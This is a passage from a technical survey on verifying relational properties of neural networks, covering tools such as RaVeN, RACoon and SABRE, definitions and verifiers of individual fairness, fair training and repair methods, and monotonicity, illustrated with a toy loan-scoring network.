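The next step was to combine bounds on the differences with bounds on each run. RaVeN, a 2024 verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, does this for every neuron, as Fukuda and colleagues explain. If a neuron is certainly off in both runs, its difference is 0, however much its input changes. If it is certainly on in one run and off in the other, the difference is plus or minus its value in the run where it is on. RaVeN falls back on the two lines when the bounds don't settle whether the neuron is on in either run. It doesn't split these cases, so it is fast but often inconclusive. TwoSafe, the tool from the section on self-composition, also tracks differences, but it describes them with zonotopes,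 which are sets of linear expressions that share unknowns between the two runs.

### One perturbation for many images

Two other tools in this line of work address a property of more than two runs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes a network misclassify many different images. For example, an attacker could put a sticker on a camera lens to affect every picture. The runs start from different images but share the perturbation, so a verifier that treats them separately allows a different perturbation for each image.

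*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) shows how to use the fact that two runs share the same perturbation. Suppose the same perturbation δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, is applied to two images. One image's margin, meaning the lead of the correct class, is at least 0.05 + δ, and the other's is at least 0.05 − δ. Either bound can drop to −0.05, so separate checks can't rule out a mistake on either image. But the average of the two bounds is 0.05 for every δ, so at least one margin is always positive, and no single perturbation makes the network misclassify both images.

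Their tool, RACoon, generalises this average. Let the margin of image i be at least a_i + L_i·δ, where L_i has one entry L_ij for every pixel j and each pixel may change by at most ε. For two images, RACoon looks for non-negative weights λ1 and λ2 that add up to 1 and maximise:

λ1·a1 + λ2·a2 − ε · Σ_j |λ1·L1j + λ2·L2j|

A positive result proves that no shared perturbation makes the network misclassify both images. Putting all the weight on one image is the same as checking that image separately, so the combined check is never worse than the separate checks. In the example, equal weights make the sum over pixels zero and the result 0.05.

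The linear bounds also depend on the choice of slopes, because a ReLU that might be on or off has many valid lower bounds. Earlier tools chose these slopes for each run separately. RACoon adjusts the slopes and weights together by gradient descent to find bounds that are useful in combination. For more than two images, it tries small groups, since checking every group would take too long. It then uses MILP to calculate how many images one perturbation can affect. The MILP has binary variables only for the output conditions, at most one per run and class, instead of one per run and ReLU.

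The same method bounds the worst-case Hamming distance. Suppose a network reads a string of 20 handwritten binary digits through a faulty camera that distorts every image in the same way. The worst-case Hamming distance is the largest number of digits the network can get wrong. For one digit network, checking the images separately gave an average upper bound of 12 errors, and RACoon reduced it to 3.

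Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, add branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until rough bounds suffice in each. Existing complete verifiers already did this for single runs, without using the connections between runs. RACoon used those connections but didn't split the problem. One of the two algorithms in *RABBit*, called strong bounding, branches over all the runs and applies the combined bounds at every step, which gives tighter bounds than either approach alone.

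### SABRE: splitting on the difference

RABBit splits on whether a neuron is on or off in a given run. Fukuda and colleagues argue that for global robustness it often helps more to split on whether the neuron's input rises or falls between the runs. Their tool SABRE (2026) does this as follows:

1. Run RaVeN on the whole problem. If the bound on the output difference is within the permitted change, the property holds.
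2. Otherwise, take the pair of inputs that seems to violate the property and run the network on both. If their outputs really differ too much, the property fails.
3. If it was a false alarm, choose a neuron whose Δz may be positive or negative, and create two subproblems, one with Δz ≥ 0 and one with Δz ≤ 0.
4. Bound each subproblem with a linear program, and keep splitting until every subproblem is proved, a real violation turns up or time runs out.

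The split helps because the two lines enclose a parallelogram, but the possible combinations of Δz and Δh fill only two triangles inside it, one where both changes are positive and one where both are negative. Once the sign is known, only one triangle remains, and the linear constraints fit it exactly.

#### Choosing where to split

A network can have thousands of neurons to choose from, and solving two new linear programs for each would take far too long. SABRE instead uses the dual of the linear program to estimate the benefit of choosing each neuron. The dual is a second optimisation problem whose solutions give valid bounds for the first. Here the dual bound is a sum in which each neuron has its own terms, and a single backward pass through the network computes the weights in those terms.

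SABRE recalculates each candidate neuron's terms as if the sign of its difference were known, then splits on the neuron with the largest estimated improvement. The recalculation takes a fixed number of operations per candidate. Fukuda and colleagues compared this method with choosing a neuron at random. SABRE solved 204 problems that RaVeN had not, and random choice solved 116 such problems.

#### Results on 817 problems

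The main comparison is with two methods that split on single neurons instead of differences. ClasIS uses the standard selection rule for single runs and stands in for RABBit, which Fukuda and colleagues couldn't test directly because it targets universal perturbations. DualIS uses SABRE's dual estimate but still splits on single neurons. In the table, the RaVeN column shows how many problems were solved without splitting, and the last three columns show how many more each splitting method solved. The percentages are the average share of the time limit used, over all problems that at least one of the three splitting methods solved.

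| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | ClasIS | DualIS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 (88%) | 9 (89%) | 67 (34%) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 (79%) | 27 (73%) | 54 (31%) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 (89%) | 8 (91%) | 27 (71%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 (72%) | 31 (69%) | 23 (75%) |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 (61%) | 23 (67%) | 33 (51%) |

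Besides the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the benchmarks cover handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The time limit was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and between 30 minutes and 2 hours for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, depending on the permitted distance between the inputs.

Together with RaVeN, SABRE solved 319 of the 817 problems, compared with 208 for ClasIS and 213 for DualIS. Its advantage was largest on ACAS Xu, where it added more than five times as many solutions as either alternative. In a separate test, Fukuda and colleagues searched for the largest distance between inputs at which each method could prove the property. On many ACAS Xu and fully connected MNIST problems, only SABRE proved it at a nonzero distance.

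CIFAR-10 is the exception. At the smallest distance between inputs, 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each of the others solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and each of the others solved 4. The size of the differences probably explains this. If Δz is already confined to a narrow range, learning its sign removes little error, and most of the uncertainty comes from neurons that may be on or off. The CIFAR-10 network has many more such neurons than the other convolutional networks.

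For the three image datasets, "global" means only that both inputs can vary within a small box around a given image, with each pixel within 2/256 to 12/256 of its original value. These are still two-run problems because neither input is fixed, but the proofs don't cover images outside the boxes. Only the ACAS Xu problems cover larger regions, which come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark.

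#### Why SABRE is incomplete

SABRE can run out of useful splits without reaching an answer, as it does on the loan network. Both hidden neurons have Δz = d, so the only cases are d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0. In the first case, Δh1 and Δh2 each lie between 0 and d, so Δf lies between −2d and d, and the bound is still 0.2. The second case gives the same bound with the signs reversed. Adding the usual linear bounds on the neurons in each run lowers the bound only to about 0.18, and no signs are left to split on. SABRE therefore can't prove a limit of 0.15 for this network, even though the true maximum is 0.1.

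The sign of Δz doesn't determine Δh. If a neuron's input rises by 0.1, its output may rise by anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on whether the neuron is on in each run. Considering every combination of on and off neurons across both runs would make the network linear in each case, and linear programming could then give the exact answer. However, the number of cases can be exponential.

Fukuda and colleagues chose to split only on differences because hard problems usually have more such splits than SABRE can make within the time limit. They leave combining the two kinds of split to future work. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that combining them would help, since each kind did better at some distances.

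### What several runs cost

Banerjee and Singh timed separate and joint verification on the same networks, which shows how much extra time joint verification takes. The percentages in the table are the share of images that the verifier proves will still be classified correctly, whichever shared perturbation an attacker chooses. Each test uses 20 images for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The names in brackets are training methods, two of which, DiffAI and IBP, are meant to make networks robust.

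| Network | Images checked separately | RACoon | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small (standard) | 38.5% in 0.01 s | 54.0% in 5.20 s | about 500 times |
| MNIST, large (DiffAI) | 81.5% in 1.85 s | 91.5% in 7.60 s | 4 times |
| CIFAR-10, small (IBP) | 17.0% in 0.02 s | 39.0% in 6.76 s | about 300 times |
| CIFAR-10, large (DiffAI) | 17.0% in 1.33 s | 25.0% in 11.92 s | 9 times |

Across all the tests, RACoon took from 4 to about 700 times as long as separate checks. It took about 2 to 12 seconds on every network, so the ratio is high mainly where separate checks are almost instant. The largest ratios are imprecise because they divide by times of about a hundredth of a second. All these times are well below the 200 seconds per run that the verification competition allowed for similar networks.

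These figures are for incomplete methods, which stop after computing bounds. Splitting takes more computation because each subproblem needs its own bounds, and SABRE used 116 subproblems on average to solve its additional ACAS Xu problems. The amount of computation also depends on how much the inputs may differ. Fukuda and colleagues varied the share of input dimensions that could change in 45 problems. When an eighth of the dimensions could change, about 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs in the two copies of the network could be either on or off, and SABRE solved 41 problems. When all the dimensions could change, about 406 ReLUs could be either on or off, and SABRE solved 24. The number ClasIS solved fell from 39 to 15.

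What counts as feasible therefore depends on the kind of guarantee:

- **Exact answers over the whole domain.** In the 2022 tests, MILP handled 32 neurons in 74 seconds but couldn't finish 64 in a day.
- **Decisions above a confidence threshold.** TwoSafe, as described earlier, handled networks with 300 to 500 ReLUs.
- **Upper bounds over the whole domain.** The method of Wang and colleagues handled 5,824 neurons in 3.5 hours, with a bound up to three times the largest change that a search could find.
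- **Pairs of inputs near a given image.** On the convolutional MNIST network with 9,518 neurons, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 50 of 156 problems, with 10 minutes for each.

This is a large advance on 2017, but it still covers only small networks. Banerjee and Singh note that RACoon, like other deterministic verifiers, doesn't scale to networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet.

### Pairs of runs in the verification competition

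The yearly competition for neural network verifiers has driven progress on verifying properties of single runs, partly because every tool is tested on the same problems. In 2025, the file format was still an obstacle to verifying properties of pairs of runs, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* removed that obstacle for 2026.

Translating a benchmark into the new format doesn't change what it tests. Fukuda and colleagues used the competition's standard datasets, but the original problems typically concern local robustness, so they had to write two-run versions themselves. The 2026 benchmark on aircraft components comes closer to testing two-run properties because it checks monotonicity, but only around given points.

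## Individual fairness: definitions, verifiers and certified training

The methods described so far can check almost any requirement on pairs of inputs. For fairness, the hardest step is deciding, before any check, which pairs of people deserve the same treatment. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and a network can satisfy one while violating another.

### Three definitions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their definition needs a metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the task in question. The classifier may decide partly at random, so it assigns each person a a probability distribution M(a) over outcomes. The requirement, known as a Lipschitz condition, is:

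for all people a and b: D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b)

Here D measures the distance between two distributions. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the simplest choice for D is the difference between the two approval probabilities.

The randomness matters because a lender who uses a fixed threshold approves each applicant with probability 0 or 1, so any approved applicant must be at distance 1 or more from any refused one. If small differences in income mean small distances, only constant deterministic classifiers can satisfy this condition, as with exact global robustness.

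Suppose the lender instead approves each loan with probability 2·(f + 0.1), which runs from 0 to 1 as the score f runs from −0.1 to 0.4. Let the distance between two applicants be twice the difference between their incomes, regardless of group. The condition holds within each group, because the score never changes faster than income, but it fails between groups. At an income of 0.8, applicants with s = 0 get the loan with probability 0.8 and applicants with s = 1 with probability 0.4, although the distance between them is zero.

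Attribute-flip fairness needs only a list of protected attributes. It requires the decision on (x, s) to equal the decision on (x, s′) for all x, s and s′. This is noninterference with s as the secret and the decision as the public output. The original loan network violates it at every income above 0.75.

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) require that the distribution of predictions for an individual would have been the same if that person's protected attribute had been different. Changing the attribute also changes everything it causes, so the definition needs a causal model of how the variables influence one another.

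For example, suppose each applicant has an earning ability u, which the lender can't see, and employers pay people with s = 1 less for the same ability, so x = u − 0.1s. The table compares four decision rules using the same metric as before.

| Decision rule | Lipschitz condition | Attribute-flip fairness | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if x ≥ 0.65 | fails | holds | fails |
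| Approve with probability x | holds | holds | fails |
| Approve if x + 0.1s ≥ 0.65 | fails | fails | holds |
| Original loan network | fails | fails | fails |

An applicant with an ability of 0.7 earns 0.7 if s = 0 and 0.6 if s = 1. A fixed income threshold of 0.65 treats equal incomes equally, but it approves this applicant if s = 0 and refuses them if s = 1. Adding 0.1s to the income corrects for the lower pay, so the decision depends only on ability. But then two people who both earn 0.6 get different decisions if their values of s differ. Under this causal model, no rule that approves high incomes and refuses low ones can satisfy both attribute-flip and counterfactual fairness.

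The two definitions coincide when the protected attribute affects no other input. Wurm uses the name "counterfactual fairness" for this simpler case in the complexity results. With a deterministic causal model like the one above, Kusner's version still constrains two linked runs, on (x, 0) and (x − 0.1, 1), so a product network can check it.

The standard example in this literature is predicting first-year law school grades from college grades and an entrance exam. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) applies Kusner's causal model to 21,791 student records. In this model, sex, race and an unobserved variable called knowledge influence all the grades. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) explains that one way to get a fair predictor is to postulate a deterministic model and predict only from its unobserved variables. In the lender example, the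 rule based on x + 0.1s does this.

### Why group fairness is different

Group fairness compares statistics of a population. Its best-known form, statistical parity, requires each group to have the same approval rate. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the loan network approves 35 percent of applicants with s = 0 and 10 percent of those with s = 1. If all applicants earn between 0.65 and 0.75, it approves everyone in both groups. Whether the same network satisfies parity therefore depends on the population, so no pair of its runs can prove a violation, and statistical parity isn't a 2-safety property. A verifier also needs a probability model of the population, as Khedr and Shoukry point out. Of the two such tools they describe, FairSquare uses numerical integration and scales poorly to neural networks, while VeriFair uses sampling and scales better but gives no worst-case proof.

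Statistical parity can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. A lender could approve the right share of a group while deliberately choosing its least creditworthy members. Dwork and colleagues prove that their Lipschitz condition guarantees parity between two groups exactly when the groups are close in earthmover distance. This distance is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other.

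### Objections and replies

Someone has to choose the metric, and a bad choice makes the Lipschitz condition worthless. If we add 0.8 to the distance between any two applicants from different groups, the random version of the loan network now satisfies the condition, even though applicants with an income of 0.9 get the loan with probability 1 if s = 0 and 0.2 if s = 1. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) argues that similarity has to come from human judgment in context, which can introduce bias of its own.

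Dwork and colleagues accept that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They argue that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores, and that publishing them would at least let others challenge them. Another option is to ask people about particular pairs of individuals. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal by Christina Ilvento that relies on a human arbiter. However, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that a sampling-based approach can't guarantee fairness for every pair.

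Verification tools mostly avoid the problem by using simple metrics. In Khedr and Shoukry's definition, two people are similar if each feature differs by no more than a fixed tolerance for that feature. Setting the tolerance to zero for all unprotected features gives attribute-flip fairness.

A more serious objection to attribute-flip fairness is that other inputs, called proxies, can carry the same information as the protected attribute. Suppose the loan network reads a postcode marker z instead of s, and z is 1 in neighborhoods where nearly everyone has s = 1. Flipping s no longer changes the output, so the network passes, but it treats almost everyone as it did before. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls ignoring the protected attribute too permissive, since zip codes can correlate strongly with ethnicity. Dwork and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders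 refused service to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there. They add that months of browsing history can reveal group membership even if no one has noticed the connection.

The other two definitions can handle proxies such as postcode. A metric can set the distance between people from different postcodes to zero, and a causal model can include the effect of group on postcode. Attribute-flip fairness requires the user to add postcode to the protected attributes, which also rules out any legitimate use of it.

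A network with no input for the protected attribute s satisfies attribute-flip fairness exactly, so no verifier is needed. Khedr and Shoukry point out that dropping the attribute doesn't remove discrimination, because other features may predict it. But a proof of attribute-flip fairness doesn't rule out discrimination through these proxies either. Verification is more useful for networks that do read the protected attribute, such as those bought from a supplier, and for definitions that also let other features differ slightly.

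Flipping an input may also describe a person who couldn't exist. In the Adult income dataset, changing only the sex of a married man produces a woman whose recorded relationship is "husband". Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* and use simple rules to exclude some impossible combinations. The problem affects counterexamples more than proofs, because a proof that covers impossible people also covers the possible ones, while a counterexample may involve only impossible people.

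A causal model would change "husband" to "wife" along with the sex, but someone has to supply the model. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) notes that several causal models can fit the same data, so the data alone may not show which is right. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models make explicit the assumptions that other notions of fairness leave unstated. In the lender's case, someone who objects to the rule x + 0.1s can at least dispute the figure of 0.1.

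### Splitting the domain

Protected attributes usually take only a few values, so a verifier for attribute-flip fairness can fix s in each copy of the network and check each combination of values separately. The two runs share all their other inputs, so if the verifier splits only those inputs, both runs of every pair stay in the same piece and it can check each piece alone. This isn't valid when it splits the whole input domain, because the two runs of a pair can then fall in different pieces.

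Splitting also makes the network simpler, because many ReLUs are always on or always off within a small piece. A verifier can prune the ones that are always off. For the loan network, three pieces are enough:

- For incomes up to 0.7, h2 is off in both groups. What remains of the network doesn't read s, so this piece is fair.
- For incomes from 0.7 to 0.75, scores are at least 0.2 for s = 0 and at least 0.15 for s = 1. Everyone gets the loan, so this piece is fair too.
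- For incomes above 0.75, scores are at least 0.25 for s = 0 and below 0.15 for s = 1, so every income in this piece gives a violation.

The network is therefore fair on 75 percent of the income range and unfair on 25 percent. These percentages are more informative than a single counterexample, but they aren't shares of people, since few applicants may have incomes above 0.75.

### Verifiers from Libra to FairQuant

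Libra, which Urban and colleagues introduced in 2020, was an early tool of this kind for neural networks. Khedr and Shoukry explain that it splits the input space into pieces and combines forward and backward analysis. Forward analysis computes which neurons can be on in each piece, and backward analysis works out which inputs could lead to a given decision. If the same unprotected values could lead to both decisions, the network may be biased there.

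Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair (2022), the product-network method described earlier, can also handle small differences in other features. It divides the input space into one piece for each combination of categorical values. The networks tested had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. For networks with ordinary training, CertiFair certified attribute-flip fairness on 1.8 percent of the pieces for Adult, 14.8 percent for German Credit, 34.2 percent for Law School and 47.2 percent for COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending.

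The same paper shows why local checks are not enough. For one Adult network, Khedr and Shoukry let each feature differ by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier found no violation near any of the training examples, but it could certify only 66 percent of the pieces of the whole domain.

Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan (2023), splits the domain more finely, prunes neurons in each piece and passes the pruned network to an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. It can stop with a partial result when time runs out. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. For one network trained on the Adult dataset, Fairify made 16,000 pieces and took 178 minutes to process 21 of them. It found violations in 15 and could not decide the other 6.

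Akash and colleagues tested 20 of these small networks, with 10 to 318 neurons each, using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) instead of an SMT solver. Their tool, HyFair, found more violating pairs than Fairify on 17 of the 20. On one Adult network, HyFair took half a second on average to find the first violation, compared with 82 seconds for Fairify.

Akash and colleagues also say that they certified two of the Bank Marketing networks as fair, but their own results show that Fairify found violations in both. A sound proof can't coexist with a real counterexample to the same property. They acknowledge that their certification depends on the solver's time limit, which was 100 seconds, and on the starting point. The two certificates may therefore mean only that the solver found no violation.

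FairQuant, by Kim, Wang and Wang, uses bounds instead of an exact solver and splits a piece further when the bounds are too loose. If the bounds show that everyone in a piece gets the loan with s = 0 and nobody does with s = 1, the whole piece is unfair. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) say that FairQuant scales better and is more precise than earlier tools, and that it measures how much of the domain is certainly fair or certainly unfair.

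Some of the domain usually stays undecided. In the loan network, any piece with incomes on both sides of 0.65 contains approvals and refusals in both groups. A method that bounds the two groups separately can't settle such a piece, however small. Pruning h2 settles it here, because the two copies are then identical.

### Training with a fairness penalty

Verification can show that a network is unfair but doesn't fix it, so CertiFair also adds an unfairness penalty to the usual training objective. The local penalty bounds the worst loss among people similar to each training example. The global penalty bounds the largest difference between the two outputs of the product network and doesn't depend on the training data.

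The table shows test accuracy, followed by the share of pieces that the verifier certified for attribute-flip fairness.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Global penalty | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6%, 1.8% | 82.3%, 97.9% | 83.3%, 95.3% |
| German Credit | 75.3%, 14.8% | 72.7%, 92.6% | 69.7%, 82.7% |
| COMPAS | 68.3%, 47.2% | 65.1%, 100% | 63.8%, 100% |
| Law School | 87.6%, 34.2% | 84.9%, 70.1% | 86.7%, 86.5% |

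The global penalty reduced accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. Only the COMPAS networks were fair on every piece. For the others, the guarantee covers only the certified pieces.

Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if the global bound reaches zero. But the bound in their formula covers all pairs of inputs, similar or not, so it can reach zero only if the network gives every input the same score. The useful guarantees come from running the verifier after training.

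The same formula suggests that a strong penalty pushes a network towards constant answers. Khedr and Shoukry check for this by reporting how often each network gives the positive answer. For the Adult network in the table, the rate fell only from 20.8 to 18.1 percent, so that network still distinguishes between people. On German Credit, they also tested a stricter property that lets numerical features differ slightly. With the weakest penalty, 8.6 percent of the pieces were certified and accuracy was 74.3 percent. With a moderate penalty, 95.1 percent were certified and accuracy was 73.0 percent. With the strongest, all the pieces were certified, but accuracy fell to 66.3 percent, which is lower than the accuracy of calling everyone in that dataset a good risk.

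### Starting from a fair network

Zhang and Sun's method, from August 2025, starts with a network that is already fair and tries to keep it fair during training. It works in two stages:

1. Give every weight a tiny random value, so that the network treats everyone almost alike, and prove with Fairify that this network is fair on the whole domain.
2. Train it with randomised response. For each training example, the algorithm keeps the true value of the protected attribute with a fixed probability and otherwise substitutes another value at random. Zhang and Sun choose the probability so that, on average, the updates don't make the network depend on the attribute.

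The first stage worked on all six datasets, with proofs taking 2 to 38 minutes. The table compares the final networks with ordinarily trained ones. "Unchanged" is the share of people in the test data whose decision stays the same when the protected attribute changes.

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy at the start | Ordinary training: accuracy, unchanged | New method: accuracy, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
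| Adult, gender | 75.4% | 83.3%, 96.4% | 83.2%, 100% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 71.0% | 89.0%, 84.2% | 88.5%, 100% |
| German Credit, gender | 75.6% | 75.5%, 87.0% | 75.0%, 100% |
| COMPAS, race | 55.6% | 72.5%, 90.1% | 67.8%, 100% |
| Heritage Health, gender | 68.0% | 80.7%, 64.1% | 80.7%, 100% |
| Law School, gender | 73.7% | 84.4%, 25.6% | 84.4%, 100% |

Accuracy hardly fell except on COMPAS, where it dropped by almost 5 percentage points. The German Credit result is weak evidence, because training didn't improve on the initial network. Training on Adult took only 2 percent longer than usual. The method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters, far larger than the networks Fairify can verify.

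The initial proofs cover the whole domain, but the guarantee for the trained networks is weaker than Zhang and Sun claim. Their final proposition states that training preserves fairness with certainty, but the theorem behind it shows only that the network is "expected" to be fair after one update, and its proof relies on approximations for small updates.

A very small network shows the difference. Let the score be w·s, with s coded as −1 or 1 and w starting at 0, so that everyone gets the same score. If randomised response replaces s with a fair coin toss, each training example is equally likely to push w up or down, so the average push is zero. But in a batch of 64 examples, the size Zhang and Sun use, the pushes cancel exactly only about one time in ten. Otherwise, w moves away from zero and the score depends on s. In a larger network, even a tiny dependence can change the decision for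 someone close enough to the threshold.

Zhang and Sun bound the probability that a single update strays too far, and larger samples make this less likely. This isn't a proof about a network after thousands of updates. They could have tested the claim by running Fairify on the trained networks, but they only changed the attributes of people in the test data. They also didn't compare their method with removing the protected input, which would have given an exact guarantee.

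Zhang and Sun compare their method with three others, whose guarantees differ in scope. LCIFR learns a representation that places similar people close together, and certifies fairness around given individuals. U-DIF gives a guarantee for populations whose distribution is close to that of the data. Benussi and colleagues bound the largest change in output over the whole domain. This bound is closer to Dwork's condition than to a guarantee about decisions.

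### Repairing an unfair network

Retraining may be impossible if the network came from a supplier who keeps the training data private. ProF, the repair method that Ma and colleagues published in May 2026, needs only a few hundred training examples. It takes 100 people from the training data and considers everyone similar to each of them. The repair has two steps:

1. Compute bounds on the values in the last hidden layer for each set of similar people, and adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent to shrink these bounds. An additional term in the objective preserves accuracy.
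2. Find the smallest change to the output layer that gives everyone in each set the same decision. This is a MILP problem with one binary variable per set, which records whether the set gets a positive or a negative decision.

The second step multiplies unknown weight changes by unknown hidden values, which a linear solver can't do directly. Ma and colleagues use linear programming duality to replace the worst case over the hidden values with new variables that make the constraints linear. The number of binary variables depends on the number of sets, so it doesn't grow with the network.

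Suppose we use the second step to repair the loan network only for the applicants with an income of 0.8, whose scores are 0.3 and 0.1. The smallest change is to add 0.05 to the constant in the output layer. The scores become 0.35 and 0.15, and both applicants get the loan. But at an income of 0.9 the new scores are 0.45 and 0.05, so the decision still depends on the group. The unfair part of the income range has only shrunk from 25 to 20 percent.

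ProF's guarantee likewise covers only the 100 chosen people and everyone similar to them. Ma and colleagues measured fairness elsewhere by testing. The table shows how often changing the protected attribute changes the decision, first in the full dataset and then among 100,000 random inputs.

| Dataset and attribute | Unfair in dataset | Unfair among random inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, age | 44.9% → 0.5% | 10.9% → 1.0% | 73.9% → 70.3% |
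| Adult, age | 21.6% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 0.3% | 85.2% → 83.7% |
| Adult, race | 4.2% → 1.5% | 0.5% → 0.3% | 85.2% → 82.1% |
| German Credit, gender | 2.6% → 0% | 7.4% → 0% | 72.7% → 69.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 1.1% → 0.3% | 6.7% → 1.3% | 89.5% → 89.4% |

Across the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, ProF reduced the unfair share of the dataset from 10.6 to 0.4 percent on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The best earlier method, GRFT, left 3.0 percent unfair and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. A ProF repair took 18 seconds on average. Specialised test generators also found far fewer violations after repair. The German Credit result again needs caution, because an accuracy of 69.7 percent is about what a network would get by classifying every applicant as a good risk.

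Ma and colleagues also tried looser definitions of similarity. On Adult, for example, two similar people could differ by one working hour a week as well as in the protected attribute, so removing the protected input wouldn't be enough to satisfy the requirement. Across six such tests, the unfair share of the dataset fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percent on average, and the guarantee again held for all the chosen people.

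### How many outcomes can one person get?

Attribute-flip fairness treats all violations alike, whether a person gets two slightly different scores or twenty very different ones. In December 2025, Akash and colleagues proposed counting the outcomes. They fix a person's unprotected features, try the possible combinations of protected values, and sort the resulting scores into bins 0.05 wide. If the scores fall into k different bins, the person is "k-discriminated", and the groups of scores are called discrimination clusters.

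Suppose the group marker in the loan network can take the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At an income of 0.6, h2 is off for everyone and k is 1. At 0.75, four groups score 0.25 and the fifth scores 0.15, so k is 2. At 0.9, the scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so k is 5. A search for violating pairs could report any income above 0.75, while the count shows that the network treats applicants with an income of 0.9 much more arbitrarily than those just above 0.75.

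A limit of k outcomes per person is a (k + 1)-safety property, because it takes k + 1 runs to show that someone can get more than k different outcomes. Proving that nobody can get more than k therefore requires k + 1 copies of the network, so HyFair uses exact verification only for pairs. When it finds a violating pair, it starts a random search from that pair for people with more clusters, and returns to the solver for a new starting point when the search gets stuck. The highest k it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

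Akash and colleagues ran this search for four hours on each of 18 networks. The highest k was between about 16 and 20 on the Adult networks and between 6 and 9 on the Bank networks. There are only 20 bins, so on some Adult networks the same person could score almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on the protected attributes. These extreme cases can be rare. For one Adult network, the search found an average of 2,245 people with at least one violation, but fewer than four of them reached the highest k of 19. Some of the combinations may also describe impossible people, which would raise the count.

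To reduce the problem, Akash and colleagues fitted decision trees that describe where high values of k occur. They used the trees as rules that stop the network from answering in those regions and as a source of examples for retraining. The table gives the share of inputs tried during the search that showed a violation, followed by the average highest k.

| Network | Original | With rules | Retrained | Both |
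|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 2 | 87.7%, 19.0 | 37.6%, 18.2 | 48.5%, 20.0 | 37.8%, 19.5 |
| Adult 8 | 57.0%, 16.9 | 24.1%, 16.0 | 81.3%, 20.0 | 82.4%, 20.0 |
| Adult 12 | 70.8%, 20.0 | 0.3%, 19.2 | 62.8%, 15.0 | 47.1%, 14.2 |
| Bank 3 | 26.5%, 9.0 | 0.1%, 7.2 | 19.2%, 9.0 | 5.5%, 9.0 |

Retraining lowered accuracy by at most 2 percent but often raised the highest k, and on Adult 8 it also made violations more common. The rules worked better, although they hardly reduced the worst cases on the Adult networks. They also leave some people without an answer, which the accuracy figures don't seem to reflect, since the reported accuracy is almost always the same with and without the rules. For Adult 2, one rule applies to people who work about 39 to 64 hours a week, and also depends on their marital status, type of employer and country of birth. Refusals may therefore be more common in some groups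 than in others.

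## Monotonicity: checking it and building it in

Fairness compares two people who should get the same outcome, while monotonicity compares two people when one should do at least as well as the other. To specify monotonicity, a user only has to name the inputs and the direction in which each should move the score, which is usually easier than choosing a similarity metric. The simplest way to guarantee attribute-flip fairness is to remove the attribute from the inputs, but a network can be built to be monotone in an input and still use it.

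### One input, several inputs and decisions

The loan score is monotone in income if f(x, s) ≤ f(x′, s) whenever x ≤ x′. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) defines monotonicity in several inputs together. If none of the chosen inputs falls and the others stay fixed, the score must not fall. For an input that should lower the score, such as debt, the inequality reverses.

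*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is enough to check each chosen input separately. We can get from the lower applicant to the higher one by raising one input at a time, and if no step lowers the score, the higher applicant scores at least as high as the lower one.

This only works if every such step is safe everywhere in the domain. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, where the predicted risk of reoffending should rise with four counts from a person's criminal record. For one person, the predicted risk rose with each count when they varied it alone. But they also found an input that differed only in having one or more lower counts, and it got a higher risk score. They call a network individually monotone at an input if no such counterexample exists for that input. For s = 0, the loan network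 is individually monotone at an income of 0.85, but not at 1, because an applicant with an income of 0.9 scores higher.

For a classifier, the requirement can apply to the score or only to the decision. With s = 0, the loan network's decisions are monotone even though its score isn't, because the network approves everyone with an income of at least 0.65. With s = 1, it approves an applicant with an income of 0.7 and refuses one with an income of 0.8, so neither its decisions nor its score is monotone.

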